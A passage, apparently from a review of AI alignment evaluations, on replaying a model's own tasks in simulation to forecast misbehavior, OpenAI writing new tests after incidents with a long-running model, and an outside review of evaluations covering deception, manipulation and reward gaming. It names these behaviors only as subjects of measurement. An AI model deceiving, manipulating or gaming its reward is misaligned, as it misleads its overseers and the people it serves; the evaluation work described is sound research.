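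GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates in these simulated tasks were also close to its rates in real use. That comparison replays a model's own tasks, so it tests the simulated tools but not how well the method forecasts a new model's behavior. The researchers used the method to predict that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they don't report whether it was. The record of the original task also becomes less useful as a new model's actions differ more from the old model's, and a more capable model's actions are likely to differ more.

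OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked for long periods after incidents with it, then wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It argues that a test should match real tasks in length as well as content, and reports that improving on these tests made the model safer in use. Like any set of prompts selected for difficulty, these tests have a selection bias, so they can't show how often new failures will occur. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week outside review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviors such as deception, manipulation and gaming the reward.
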